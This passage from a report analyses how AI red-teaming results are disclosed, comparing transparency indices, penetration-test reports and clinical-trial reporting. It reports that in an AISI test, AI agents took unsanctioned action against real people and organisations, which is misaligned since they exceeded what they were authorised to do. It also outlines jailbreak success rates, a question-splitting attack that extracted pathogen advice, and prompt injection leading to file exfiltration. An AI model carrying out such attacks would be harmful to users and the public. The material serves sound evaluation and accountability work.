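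The table helps prevent the common mistake of using evidence for one claim to support another. Zero Energy is evidence of what a model can do, but it isn't evidence that the safeguards would fail, because AISI had turned them off. A joint assessment by AISI and CAISI found that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, trails the leading closed US models on cyberattacks. That finding supports a comparison between the models, but Kimi K3 could still be dangerous.

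AISI's September test of Astra doesn't fit any of the three rows, because it measured what the model tends to do when nobody has authorised an attack. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that the playbook doesn't establish how to evaluate claims about such tendencies. This gap matters because much of the concern about incidents like the attack on Hugging Face comes from those claims.

Neither OpenAI's playbook nor the Canadian advice explicitly asks evaluators to list the risk areas that nobody tested. The playbook generally asks for more disclosure than the Canadian advice, but it leaves out conflicts of interest, which the Canadian advice includes. The Canadian minimum doesn't mention how much time the evaluators had. OpenAI also asks evaluators to run at least a baseline test with Codex, its own coding software. OpenAI has an interest in how outsiders test its models, but the request is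 sensible because many customers use Codex.

### How instructions shape what testers find

In a July test by AISI, AI agents with live internet access took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. OpenAI, whose GPT-5.6 Sol was involved in two of the 19 events, says the prompt identified the networks in scope and named several systems as out of scope. AISI had meant to authorise attacks only on the simulated networks, but an agent could take a list of forbidden systems to mean that everything else was allowed. AISI had also switched off the classifiers, and notes that the public doesn't get the models under these conditions.

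Red-teamers similarly depend on their instructions. In a November 2026 study, Feffer and colleagues reviewed 228 earlier exercises and methods (38 manual and 190 automated) and identified 13 ways the instructions differed. Some instructions were a single line and others several hundred words. Some asked testers to make the AI misbehave in any way they could, while others named one risk, such as cybersecurity. Time limits ranged from 30 minutes to two weeks.

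Of the 22,500 simulated attacks run with 45 versions of the instructions, 20,812 gave usable results. Attacks succeeded less often with medium-length instructions (14.9%) than with short (18.0%) or long ones (19.2%).

They also varied how specifically the instructions described the harm. For physical harm, the broad version named only "physical harm", the narrower version named loss of life, and the most specific version added step-by-step instructions for making the poison ricin.

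| Type of harm | Broad | Narrower | Most specific |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of autonomy | 19.2% | 18.9% | 15.3% |
| Physical | 14.6% | 13.1% | 12.5% |
| Psychological | 20.7% | 16.0% | 22.7% |

The results differ more between models than these averages show. On GLM-5.2, the most heavily guarded model in the main experiment, attacks aimed at physical harm succeeded 13.9% of the time with the broad instructions and 5.3% with the most specific ones. A developer that asked its red team only about ricin could report a success rate less than half of what a broader exercise would have found for the same model.

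The evidence on precision is stronger than the evidence on length because the researchers deliberately varied precision while keeping the rest of the instructions largely the same. The patterns also held when they repeated the experiment with a more advanced model as the attacker. But the effects are modest. The features of the instructions, the type of harm and the choice of target model together explained only about 10% of the variation in whether attacks succeeded. All the attackers were AI models, and human testers may be more willing to stray from their instructions.

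Still, a red team that finds no harm in an area may have been steered away from it. Feffer and colleagues write that an exercise "cannot certify the absence of harms it never prescribed". The steering is clearest when the instructions don't mention the area, but it can also happen when they direct testers to the area's most notorious request, which the developer has probably trained the model hardest to refuse. Narrow instructions may also discourage testers from trying less obvious approaches that would have worked.

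A developer whose attacks find nothing can easily check whether the instructions explain the result by rewriting them and running the attacks again. If the attacks find nothing under both broad and specific instructions, the result is much better evidence about the model. The report should describe both versions of the instructions.

### A model statement

The invented exercise, in which 40 people attacked a chatbot for two weeks, shows what a good statement of limits might look like. The details about instructions, toxins and legal review are new.

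> We tested a pre-release version of the model for two weeks, with refusal training on and the filters off. We later repeated 100 attacks with the filters on. We did not test the released version. We attacked only in English, and only on computer security and biology. We did not test chemistry because we had no chemists, and we ran out of time to test other languages or the model's use of tools, such as running code. Our instructions on computer security included worked examples but those on biology did not, which may be one reason we found fewer problems in biology. None of our 300 attempts to get advice on making toxins succeeded. For attacks like ours, this is consistent with a true success rate of up to about 1%. We can infer little from it about attackers with more time or better tools. Fifteen of us work for the developer, which paid the other 25. Its lawyers checked this statement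 for confidential information and did not ask us to change any conclusions.

Most entries in a list of untested areas don't help attackers, though a developer might object that the list tells them where to aim. An entry saying that Spanish was not tested is little help, for example, since anybody can already try a chatbot in Spanish. An entry that named a particular nerve agent could be more useful to attackers. In that case, the developer could publish "one area of chemistry" and give the details to a regulator, or hire a chemist and test that area before release.

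## Transparency indices and ratings

Two projects turn system cards and outside evaluations into scores, so people can compare companies without reading every document. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by researchers at Stanford and other universities, counts how many of 100 specified pieces of information a company has made public. For the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, a panel of experts grades companies on how much they disclose and how good their safety work appears to be.

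### How the Foundation Model Transparency Index works

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) describes the third edition of the index, which has 100 yes-or-no indicators, each worth one point. Thirty-four cover what went into building the model, such as data and computing power. Thirty cover the model itself, including its risks, and 36 cover its use after release. Each indicator has a short definition, notes on what satisfies it, and an example of a good answer.

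The researchers contacted 23 companies. Seven of them (AI21 Labs, Amazon, Google, IBM, Meta, OpenAI and Writer) wrote reports on their main model. The researchers used public documents to write reports for Alibaba, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Midjourney, Mistral and xAI. The other ten companies declined or didn't reply, so they have no score.

Two researchers independently scored each of the 1,300 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 89.4% and settled the rest by discussion. They then sent every company its draft scores and gave it a week to respond, and many companies followed up with emails and meetings. On average, companies clarified or corrected their answers on 18.9 indicators and gained 9.7 points, while AI21 Labs gained 19. Final scores therefore partly reflect how much effort each company put into responding.

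### Results on risk, outside testing and mitigations

Ten of the 100 indicators concern the model's risks and mitigations. The table covers the six that are closest to a red-team report.

| Company | Risk results published at release | Code and prompts for repeating the risk tests | Names outside evaluators before release | Names contracted risk evaluators | Matches mitigations to risks | Tests whether mitigations work |
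|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AI21 Labs | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Amazon | No | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Writer | No | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| Google, Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Alibaba, Mistral, Midjourney | No | No | No | No | No | No |

(The entries on outside evaluators before release follow from the totals for each topic, which leave IBM and Writer as the only companies with that point.)

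Twelve of the 13 companies published tests of what their model can do, but only four published risk results at release. Google's first card for Gemini 2.5 Pro came late, so it would probably not have earned the point for risk results even if it had contained them in full. Google failed several indicators but did earn points for listing the risks it considered and its mitigations.

OpenAI and Anthropic did not earn the point for outside evaluation before release, which is odd because both earned the point for naming the parties they contract to evaluate risk. The full scoring notes may require details that the companies left out.

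The reproducibility indicators are a poor fit for red teaming. To earn one of these points, a company has to publish its code and prompts. Only IBM did so for its risk tests, and no company did for its mitigation tests. A developer that responsibly keeps a working jailbreak private scores the same as one that is merely secretive. STREAM avoids this problem by letting developers show such details to a third party instead of publishing them.

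### One indicator, one pass and one fail

A bug bounty pays outsiders for reporting flaws. To earn the point for this indicator, a company must run a public bug bounty that covers the model and explain the bounty's terms. OpenAI passed because it described its scheme extensively. Anthropic also had a scheme but failed because it did not disclose key terms.

The result seems fair. Before spending weeks looking for flaws, a tester would want to know which flaws count, how much the company pays for them, and whether it allows publication. But the result doesn't show whose scheme was better, since Anthropic's could have paid more and found more flaws.

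IBM's answer on risk evaluation passed although it contained little information. IBM gave its model's scores on a test called ATTAQ for seven kinds of harm, such as deception and violence. The scores ranged from 0.81 to 0.87, with higher being better. As quoted by Wan and colleagues, the answer has no information about severity or safeguards. Its heading refers to Granite 3.0, although the researchers were scoring Granite 3.3. This may be a typo, or IBM may have submitted results for an older model.

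### Why the fall in scores is hard to interpret

The index's average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney tied for last with 14. The top three, IBM, Writer (72) and AI21 Labs (66), sell mainly to businesses. Anthropic scored 46, Google 41, OpenAI 35 and Meta 31.

Much of the fall comes from changes in the index. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* scored 14 developers on the same 100 indicators as in 2023. For 2025, Wan and colleagues kept only nine indicators unchanged, revised, split or merged others to produce 36, and wrote 55 new ones. They also made some criteria stricter. A company could once earn a point for a vague description of what its model can do, but now it has to list the abilities it specifically trained for.

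The group of companies scored also changed. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI were new in 2025, and all four scored below average. Wan and colleagues give enough figures to compare eight companies across both years. The average for those eight fell six points, from about 53 to 47, while the overall average fell 17.

Some of the decline is real. For example, OpenAI named its computing provider in 2024 but not in 2025, and the question hadn't changed. But none of Wan and colleagues' examples of lost information is about red teaming, and two of the indicators on outside evaluation were new, so the index can't show whether red-team disclosure got better or worse.

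There doesn't seem to be a 2026 edition of the index. In July 2026, the project's home page, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), still presented the December 2025 scores as the latest. A journal published Wan and colleagues' paper in 2026, but this was not a new round of scoring.

### How the AI Safety Index works

The fourth edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains. The Risk Assessment domain has six indicators. Three cover the company's own tests, and three cover work by outsiders: independent review of the company's safety evaluations, outside testing before release, and bug bounties.

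The institute collected public documents, news reports and answers to a 35-question survey, and gave them to seven experts in AI and its governance. Each expert gave letter grades for whole domains, without fixed weights for the indicators. The institute averaged the experts' grades for each domain, then averaged the domain grades to get an overall grade, and no company got more than a C+.

The experts considered quality as well as disclosure. One objected that developers define dangerous capabilities too narrowly and don't discuss how they choose which risks to test. Another found "gaping holes" in xAI's assessment. They also noted that outside testers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind are less independent because the developer pays them. These problems would not show up in a yes-or-no indicator of whether a developer names its testers.

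OpenAI was the only company to disclose how outside testing related to its internal use of a model. It said outside testing finished only after "some period of broad internal use", and the institute then recommended that OpenAI assess these risks earlier. The experts had no specific timing to criticise at companies that did not disclose it, although OpenAI still ranked first in the domain.

The evidence can also go out of date quickly. The institute stopped collecting it on 3 June and reported that no company had run human uplift trials on the flagship models it had selected. Its selection for Anthropic was Claude Opus 4.7. Later in June, Anthropic published its card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which included uplift trials. When the index came out, readers could easily have thought the finding covered Anthropic's newest model, but it did not.

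### How the two indices compare on outside testing

Eight companies appear in both indices. The Future of Life Institute doesn't publish a separate grade for outside testing, so the table gives each company's Risk Assessment grade and the institute's main comments on outside testing. The second column shows how many of the transparency index's two points for naming evaluators each company received.

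| Company | Points for naming evaluators, 2025 (of 2) | Risk Assessment grade, 2026 | Comments on outside testing, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1 | C+ | Strong and varied, but some testers paid by OpenAI |
| Anthropic | 1 | C+ | "Minimal external footprint"; no independent audit |
| Google DeepMind | 0 | C+ | Established partnerships, some of them paid; no formal audit |
| Meta | 0 | D+ | More outside evaluations than before |
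| xAI | 0 | D- | Nothing specific |
| Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral | 0 | F | Little or nothing to assess |

Both put OpenAI and Anthropic at or near the top, and the bug bounty indicator gives OpenAI a small advantage in the transparency index as well.

The two indices disagree most about Google. One gave it no points for naming evaluators, while the other gave it the same Risk Assessment grade as OpenAI and Anthropic. The institute's evidence on Gemini 3.1 Pro describes outside tests on weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and other risks, but usually refers only to "third-party evaluators". An expert can give credit for such tests without knowing who ran them. The indices also assessed models released about a year apart, so Google may have improved.

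The three most transparent companies, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, don't appear in the AI Safety Index because the institute selects mainly companies with the most capable models. Readers therefore don't know how the institute's experts would rate IBM's testing.

Outside testing has little effect on either overall score. In the transparency index, the two points for naming evaluators and the one for a bug bounty make up 3% of the total. In the AI Safety Index, outside testing accounts for half the indicators in one of six domains, or about 8% of the overall grade if the experts weight the indicators equally. Readers interested in red teaming could therefore easily misinterpret news coverage such as Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), which reported the overall grades and changes in rank.

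No published rating seems to score red-team disclosure alone. The Future of Life Institute mentions two related projects. SaferAI, a non-profit, rates companies' safety frameworks, and AI Lab Watch, last updated in September 2025, looks at how companies try to prevent catastrophes. *Audit Cards* and STREAM come closer, but their researchers scored only a few reports and have not published regular rankings.

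### Publishing and testing

A fair criticism of transparency scores is that they reward a company for publishing, even if its tests were poor. A developer that spent months on red teaming but published nothing would get no points for it, while one that ran a quick automated test could earn the point by publishing its results.

Wan and colleagues reply that they set out to measure transparency. They see it as a means to other goals, such as reducing harm and holding companies to account, and they raised the standard for several indicators so that companies would have to publish something useful. This is a good defence of the index, but it doesn't justify using the total score as a measure of safety. OpenAI scored 35 and DeepSeek scored 32, for example, but OpenAI earned seven of the ten points on risks and mitigations, while DeepSeek earned two.

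Expert grades partly solve this problem because experts can mark down a weak test even when the company has described it in full. But it is harder to check how they reached a grade. The institute keeps each expert's grades confidential, experts can weight the indicators differently, and the institute acknowledges that their backgrounds affect their judgements. It lists the same three outside-testing indicators for every company, but a reader can't tell how much each one contributed to OpenAI's C+.

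Two indicators in the institute's Information Sharing domain also reward companies for answering the institute's own survey and for endorsing a statement that calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. Neither indicator measures good testing or useful disclosure. A company could reasonably reject the ban and still describe its red teaming in full.

### Writing to the indicator

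In 2025, Wan and colleagues gave companies an example answer for each indicator for the first time. Almost all of IBM's answers followed the format of these examples, which helps to explain its score of 95. Following the format doesn't make the answers false, and it makes them easier to compare. Wan and colleagues see companies' use of the examples as a benefit. They regard the index as a way to change companies' behaviour as well as measure it, and report that in 2024 companies published new information on an average of 16.6 indicators.

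Companies that wrote their own reports scored about twice as much on average as those whose reports the researchers wrote. Part of this gap arises because a company can use its report to publish facts that no outsider could find. To check this, Wan and colleagues compared the two groups on six indicators that depend on public material, such as published code or terms of use. Companies that wrote their own reports met 4.6 of these on average, compared with 3.5 for the others. The companies that wrote their own reports do seem to be more open, but by much less than the total scores suggest.

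Tailoring disclosures to an indicator is mainly a problem when the indicator asks for too little. A company that only names its outside evaluators earns the same point as one that also publishes their hours, access and pay. None of the short definitions of the 100 indicators mentions how long testers worked, how severe individual findings were or what was not tested, so a company could get a perfect score and still not give readers enough information to interpret a red-team result. Partial credit, as in STREAM, would give companies a reason to disclose more than the minimum.

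### What graders can't see

The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it often can't tell whether a company has poor safety practices or just doesn't publish them. It also can't check companies' claims and has to assume official reports are truthful. An F for Risk Assessment is therefore best read as a lack of public evidence. DeepSeek may have tested its V4 model for dangerous abilities, but the institute found no mention of such tests.

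The institute uses its survey to fill some of these gaps. In 2026, it asked companies for the first time to describe any financial or governance ties with each outside evaluator. *Audit Cards* found this kind of information missing from most reports. But only Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai responded, and their answers are also unverified. For the first time since the index began, xAI did not respond.

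The institute also gave its experts a summary of Chinese regulation, because companies in China may deal with regulators more than they publish voluntary commitments. This was a reasonable precaution, but that difference probably doesn't explain the failing grades for Risk Assessment, since the institute found no binding national rule in China that explicitly covers the most extreme AI risks.

Regulators could help assess disclosures that are not available to either index. The European AI Office, for example, could answer a few fixed questions about each confidential Model Report, such as whether the company stated how much time outside evaluators had, and publish only the answers. The public would then learn how complete the reports are without seeing any dangerous details.

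## Penetration-test reports as a model

A penetration test is an authorised attempt to break into a computer system with the methods a real attacker would use. A good report on the test covers most of what system cards leave out, including who did the testing and which attacks failed, but it is a private document for the organisation that commissioned it.

### Agreeing the rules and keeping a log

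*Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (Scarfone, Souppaya and colleagues, 2008) is NIST's advice to US federal agencies, and other organisations can follow it voluntarily. It divides a penetration test into planning, discovery, attack and reporting. During planning, the testers and the organisation write "rules of engagement", which the leader of the test team and a senior manager both sign.

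The guide's template for these rules covers the testers' names, the dates and hours of testing, the tools, the permitted and prohibited activities, and the conditions for stopping. It also covers the systems the testers may attack and an "exclude list" of those they must leave alone, such as a payroll database that the organisation can't risk disrupting. An AI developer that signed a similar document would already have much of its report's entry on what nobody tested.

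The testers then log each step. Scarfone and colleagues want a manual log to include at least the date and time, the tester's name, the machine used, the target, the tool and the command. The log lets the organisation tell the testers' actions from those of a real intruder. An AI developer could also use it to count the testers and get a good estimate of their hours. OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra gives neither figure for the four organisations that tried to jailbreak the model.

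### What the report contains

The voluntary Penetration Testing Execution Standard (PTES) has more detailed advice on the report itself. Its *Reporting*, a chapter in an unofficial online copy of the standard, divides the report into two parts. An executive summary gives managers the purpose of the test, an overall risk rating, the main causes of the problems and a prioritised repair plan. A technical report names the people involved on both sides, explains the scope, approach and grading scale, and then describes each weakness, with the evidence, the attack steps, the access the testers gained and a remedy.

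Testers who follow PTES also list the targets they could not break into and the defences that worked. If the client asked in advance, they report how many of the attempted attacks the defences blocked. Anthropic's biology chapter for Fable 5 had no comparable figure for its classifiers. PTES also requires the report to list every change made to the goals during the test.

PTES also asks for the root cause of each problem, which it says "is never a patch". A missing update on one machine is a symptom, and the cause may be that the company has no reliable process for installing updates.

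After the report, the organization writes a plan that assigns the repairs and sets dates for them, and then checks that they worked. Scarfone and colleagues note that a retest can confirm a repair only if it copies the original test exactly. It is cheaper to have the responsible staff sign a statement that they made the changes, but the guide warns that this is risky because nobody has technically verified them.

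Both documents describe what a good report should contain, but they don't show that ordinary reports meet that standard. Scarfone and colleagues also note that a well-documented test can mislead, because testers work under time limits that attackers don't face and because administrators sometimes tighten security settings just before a test and loosen them afterwards. An AI developer would create the same problem by testing a model behind stricter filters than those on the released version.

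### How a severity score is built

Security teams commonly grade a flaw with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which produces a score from 0 to 10. According to *CVSS*, a guide from the software company Splunk, scores up to 3.9 are low, those from 4.0 are medium, those from 7.0 are high and those from 9.0 are critical.

FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* (2023) specifies version 4.0 of the scoring system, which the non-profit association owns. An analyst first chooses values for 11 "base" metrics. Five describe how hard the flaw is to exploit, and six describe the damage to confidentiality, integrity (whether data and systems remain trustworthy) and availability, both in the flawed system and in any others affected. A company running the flawed system can then adjust the score for whether attackers are already exploiting the flaw and for its own circumstances, such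 as a machine with no connection to the internet. The calculation assumes the worst for any adjustments left blank.

A CVSS severity score comes with a line of text that records every choice used to calculate it. FIRST requires anyone who publishes a score to publish this line too, so a reader who disagrees with the score can see which choice led to it. Anthropic's statement that it found no "critical-severity jailbreak" in cybersecurity tests of Opus 5.5 would be much easier to assess if it came with a similar record.

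The table scores two invented flaws. One is a website fault that lets anyone read the whole customer database without a password. The other is the question-splitting attack from the chatbot exercise, which got the chatbot to give dangerous advice about a pathogen.

| Base metric | Database fault | Question-splitting attack |
|---|---|---|
| Where the attacker can be | Anywhere on the internet | Anywhere on the internet |
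| Attack complexity | Low | High, because the attacker has to get past the model's refusal training |
| Special conditions | None | Arguably present, because success depends partly on chance |
| Privileges needed | None | None, if anybody can open an account |
| Help from another user | None | None |
| Damage to the flawed system | Confidentiality high; integrity and availability none | None |
| Damage to other systems | None | None |
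| Score | 8.7 (high) | 0 (none) |

If the database fault also let attackers change and delete the records, its score would rise to 9.3, or critical. The attack on the chatbot scores 0 because it does no damage that CVSS measures. Nobody has stolen a customer's data and the chatbot works as well as before, but the attack could harm people who may never have used the chatbot.

CVSS has a value for human safety, but it is of little help here. FIRST applies it to flaws that damage a system's integrity or availability and could predictably injure someone, such as a fault that disables a medical device. An analyst could stretch "confidentiality" to cover dangerous knowledge that the developer wanted the model to withhold, but would then be scoring advice on a pathogen the same way as a leaked password.

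CVSS also expresses probability poorly. FIRST states that attack complexity "does not relate to the amount of time or attempts" an attacker needs. The metric for special conditions covers attacks that may need several tries, but its only values are "none" and "present". An attack that works 5% of the time would therefore get the same score as one that works 60% of the time.

Some AI findings fit the penetration-test model much better. If a prompt injection makes an AI agent send its user's files to a stranger, the user has lost confidential data in the ordinary sense, and a CVSS score and a success rate would describe the problem well. Developers need another scale for misuse, and a better starting point is OpenAI's method for Astra, which grades a jailbreak by how much forbidden help it unlocks and how much of the model's skill remains.

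### One AI finding as a penetration-test entry

The next table presents the question-splitting attack as an entry in a penetration-test report. The details not in the earlier account of the exercise are also invented.

| Penetration-test field | Entry for the AI finding | Does the field carry over? |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Pre-release chatbot, with refusal training on and filters off | Yes |
| Rules of engagement | Two weeks; English only; computer security and biology | Yes |
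| Tester and log | One outside biologist, 60 attempts over two days, with the time, prompt and reply for each | Yes |
| Evidence | Full conversations, in the private version only | Partly: the same prompts may fail next time |
| Result | 9 of 60 attempts produced a dangerous answer | Partly: many software flaws work every time |
| Access gained | – | No equivalent: the tester didn't break into anything |
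| Impact | Two biologists judged that the answers would save a trained person several weeks compared with a search engine | Partly: a penetration test has no such baseline |
| Severity | Critical, on the developer's own scale | Partly: CVSS gives 0 |
| Root cause | The model probably judges each question separately; not confirmed | Partly: testers can rarely confirm why a model failed |
| Remedy | A filter that examines the whole conversation | Partly: it makes the attack harder but doesn't remove the weakness |
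| Retest | 2 of 40 attempts got past the filter | Partly: a single retest proves little |
| Owner and deadline | Head of safeguards, 30 days | Yes |

The retest needs the most adaptation for AI systems. If a tester repeats an attack on a repaired website and it fails, that is usually good evidence that the repair worked. With a chatbot, 2 successes in 40 attempts are consistent with a true success rate of about 1% to 17%. Even with no successes in 40, the rate could be as high as 7%. An AI developer therefore has to decide in advance how many times to repeat the attack and what success rate it will accept.

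### The case for adopting cyber red teams' duties

In *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025) argue that AI red teaming should become a specialised branch of cyber red teaming and adopt its reporting practices. They cite an earlier review of 99 papers on AI red teaming and 69 on cyber red teaming. None of the AI papers described a stage for agreeing goals and rules before the attack, and none of the cyber papers described an attack on an AI component. However, published papers are weak evidence of what teams do under contract, and OpenAI and Microsoft both describe planning their exercises.

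They propose duties for both sides. The organisation under test should define the scope and the documents it expects, protect good-faith testers from legal action, and let them publish their findings after a grace period. The red team should stay within the agreed limits, demonstrate each weakness and make a fair case for how serious it is. Both should support coordinated disclosure, in which whoever finds a flaw tells the affected companies privately before making it public, so they have time to fix it.

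Coordination matters because different companies' models can share a weakness. Sinha and colleagues describe researchers who found a way to extract training data from OpenAI's model and reported it. OpenAI fixed the problem, but Google later released models with the same weakness. A notice to every major developer might have prevented this.

Opponents of the proposal think AI systems are fundamentally different from ordinary software. Some want separate disclosure centres and bug bounties for AI flaws, while others worry that existing security rules would impose the wrong structure on a fast-changing field. Sinha and colleagues reply that attackers will use whichever weakness is easier to exploit, whether it is in the model or in the software around it.

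This reply is convincing for AI agents, which read emails, run code and hold passwords. It is less convincing for a chatbot that gives advice on pathogens, because the surrounding software may have no weakness. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that cyber red teaming deals mainly with harm to organisations, while AI can harm society more widely, and they recommend bringing in virologists or psychologists for such risks. That is sensible, but it means adopting the reporting duties of cyber red teams without their way of judging harm.

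Grace periods are another difficulty, because they are meant to give developers time for a fix, and many weaknesses in AI models have no known fix. Publishing an attack after 90 days, for example, might just hand it to more people. Sinha and colleagues point out that computer security has faced this before with Spectre, a family of processor flaws that engineers can't fully remove. They suggest longer disclosure periods and separate entries for a general weakness and each specific attack that uses it. A developer could then publish that question-splitting remains a problem while keeping the working prompts private.

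Even if developers adopted all of this, the new duties would mostly be between a developer and its testers. The developer would still set the goals of the test, and the public would still depend on what the developer chose to publish.

### How European supervisors handle tests of banks

In European finance, public authorities have a role in this process. In 2018 the European Central Bank and the EU's national central banks published TIBER-EU (Threat Intelligence-Based Ethical Red Teaming), a framework for testing financial institutions with attacks modelled on those of the criminals and states most likely to target them. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, makes such tests compulsory for institutions that the authorities select. These institutions normally have to hold a test at least every three years, on the live systems that support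 their important functions.

Under Article 26 of DORA, once the institution and its testers have finished their reports and agreed on repairs, the authority receives a summary of the relevant findings, the repair plans, and documents showing that the test followed the rules. The authority then gives the institution an attestation, which allows authorities in other EU countries to recognise the test.

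| Reader | What the reader receives |
|---|---|
| The institution | The testers' full report |
| The authority overseeing the test | A summary of the findings, the repair plans and proof that the test followed the rules |
| The institution's usual supervisor | The attestation, the summary and the repair plans |
| The public | Nothing that Article 26 requires |

Officials who follow a test while it is under way may see more than the summary. The European AI Office is still entitled to more in writing than they are, because signatories of the Code of Practice send it an unredacted Model Report.

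DORA is stricter about the tests themselves. The EU's detailed rules from 2025 require an attack phase of at least 12 weeks, while the Code gives 20 business days as an example. The largest banks can use only outside testers, and other institutions that use their own staff must hire outsiders for every third test.

The attestation confirms only that the institution ran the test properly. A bank with ten serious weaknesses and a credible repair plan can receive the same attestation as a bank with none. The Code has no equivalent, but the AI Office could issue one confirming, for example, that outside testers were independent, worked for at least 20 business days and had access to a version of the model without safeguards. It could do this without revealing any attack.

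An attestation would be less useful for AI than for banking. A bank's customers don't need to know which of its servers the testers attacked, but thousands of companies may build products on the same AI model, and they need to know what the testers left out. An attestation that the test followed the rules would not include that information.

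## Clinical-trial reporting as a model

Penetration-test reports normally stay with the client. Medicine has tried harder than most fields to make researchers publish unfavourable results, first through medical journals' rules and later through law. Researchers have also measured how well both worked.

### Missing trials and switched outcomes

A company that runs four trials of a drug and publishes only the two that went well can mislead doctors even if every number it publishes is correct. *Registration, results reporting, and publication bias of clinical trials supporting FDA approval* examined trials that supported US approval of psychiatric and neurological drugs, comparing those from before and after a 2007 law on reporting.

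| | Positive trials | Other trials |
|---|---|---|
| Before the law | 72, all published accurately | 29: 12 published accurately, 7 published with a misleading interpretation, 10 unpublished |
| After the law | 35, all published accurately | 6: 5 published accurately, 1 published with a misleading interpretation |

Before the law, 71% of the trials were positive. If the seven misleading articles made their drugs look effective, a doctor who read every published article would have counted 79 successes in 91 trials, or 87%. Reporting seems to have improved after the law, but six trials are too few to be sure.

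Researchers can also switch outcomes. A trial usually measures several things, such as pain, sleep and days in hospital. If a useless drug has a 5% chance of appearing to work on each of ten unrelated measures, it has about a 40% chance of appearing to work on at least one. Researchers who choose their main outcome after seeing the data can then present a chance result as the one they set out to test. Red teams have the same freedom if they decide what counts as a successful attack after reading the model's replies.

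### Registration, the CONSORT checklist and the posting law

Registration deals with both problems. Researchers enter a trial in a public registry before they enrol anyone, and state its main outcome. Outsiders then know that the trial exists and can compare the plan with the published article. Since 2005, the journals in the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors have required registration before enrolment as a condition of publication, according to *Results and Outcome Reporting In ClinicalTrials.gov, What Makes it Happen?*

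The CONSORT checklist (Consolidated Standards of Reporting Trials) covers the article itself. The first version came out in 1996, and Hopewell, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *CONSORT 2025 statement*, set out the current one, which has 30 items. Researchers should state, among other things:

- where readers can find the trial's protocol and analysis plan
- who funded the trial, and what part the funders played in it
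- any important changes after the trial began, with reasons
- which analyses they planned in advance and which they added later

Trial reports should also include a flow diagram showing how many people the researchers assigned to each group, how many received the treatment and how many they analysed, with reasons for every loss. Suppose 100 people start a drug and 40 stop because it makes them ill. A success rate based on the other 60 would be misleading, and readers could see from the diagram that 40 people were left out. The checklist covers only reporting, so a badly designed trial can satisfy all 30 items.

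The 2007 law requires the organisations responsible for certain trials, called sponsors, to post results on ClinicalTrials.gov, a US government registry, whether or not the results are favourable. They must do so within a year of the last participant's final check on the main outcome. Regulations that took effect in 2017 clarified which trials the law covers. The law excludes many studies, including the earliest (phase 1) drug trials. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves drugs, can fine violators more than $10,000 a day.

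### How well the rules worked

Turner, Shamseer and colleagues (2012), in *Does use of the CONSORT Statement impact the completeness of reporting*, reviewed 50 evaluations covering 16,604 trials. Articles in journals that endorsed CONSORT were more complete than those in other journals on 25 of 27 measures, but only five differences were statistically significant. For example, articles in endorsing journals were 81% more likely to explain how researchers concealed which group the next participant would join.

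None of the evaluations was a randomised experiment, so journals that endorsed CONSORT may have had stricter editors. The five reviewers, four of whom also worked on CONSORT, still concluded that reporting remained inadequate and that endorsement was a weak measure, partly because journals did not tell researchers clearly what they expected. A newer survey of a narrow field, trials of a dietary fibre and heart disease risk, found significant improvement on 15 of 36 items from 2010 onwards (*Assessment of reporting quality of randomized controlled trials*). Other changes over the same years could explain some of that improvement.

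The posting law had stronger penalties, but many sponsors did not comply with it. In *Compliance with Legal Requirement to Report Clinical Trial Results on ClinicalTrials.Gov*, DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020) identified 4,209 trials whose results were due by 16 September 2019. Sponsors had posted results on time for 1,722 (40.9%) and late for 964, and had posted none for the other 1,523. The share posted on time had stopped rising in July 2018. Trials sponsored by the US government had the lowest on-time rate, at 31.4%. DeVito and colleagues estimated that the FDA could have collected over $4 billion in fines but found no record of any.

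The newest official figure is from the FDA (2026), which reported in April that 29.6% of the studies that very probably fall under the law had no results. That is a little better than the 36.2% in the 2019 data, but the two analyses defined their groups differently, so the improvement may not be real. The agency had sent reminders about more than 3,000 trials. By July, FDA's *ClinicalTrials.gov* page on enforcement listed eight formal notices and no fines. The agency sent two more notices in October, as Russo (2026) reported in *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data*.

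Marty Makary, who led the FDA when it sent the reminders, accused companies of suppressing bad results. Lawyers quoted in *FDA nudges sponsors, researchers to publish trial results* (Al-Faruque, 2026) thought many sponsors did not know they had to report or forgot the deadline. DeVito and colleagues found that sponsors with many registered trials were far more likely to report, which fits the lawyers' explanation. Forgetfulness is a less convincing excuse for a large AI developer that releases a few major models a year.

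The same law worked much better when companies were seeking drug approval. All 41 of the later trials in the psychiatric and neurological study had posted results, compared with 10 of the 101 earlier ones. According to RAPS's *Study*, sponsors also completed the studies that the FDA required at approval for nearly nine in ten drugs, and published most of the results. Companies that win approvals tend to be experienced, which may explain part of the difference, but they also know that the FDA is already examining their product.

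DeVito and colleagues blame the poor overall record on weak enforcement. That is plausible, although nobody has compared this record with one from a period of strict enforcement. UAEM, a group that campaigns for access to medicines, reports that the FDA's few formal notices were highly successful in getting results posted. When UAEM itself contacted 39 sponsors, average compliance rose by only 2.17% in about three months (*FDAAA 801 Compliance Outreach and Impact Analysis*).

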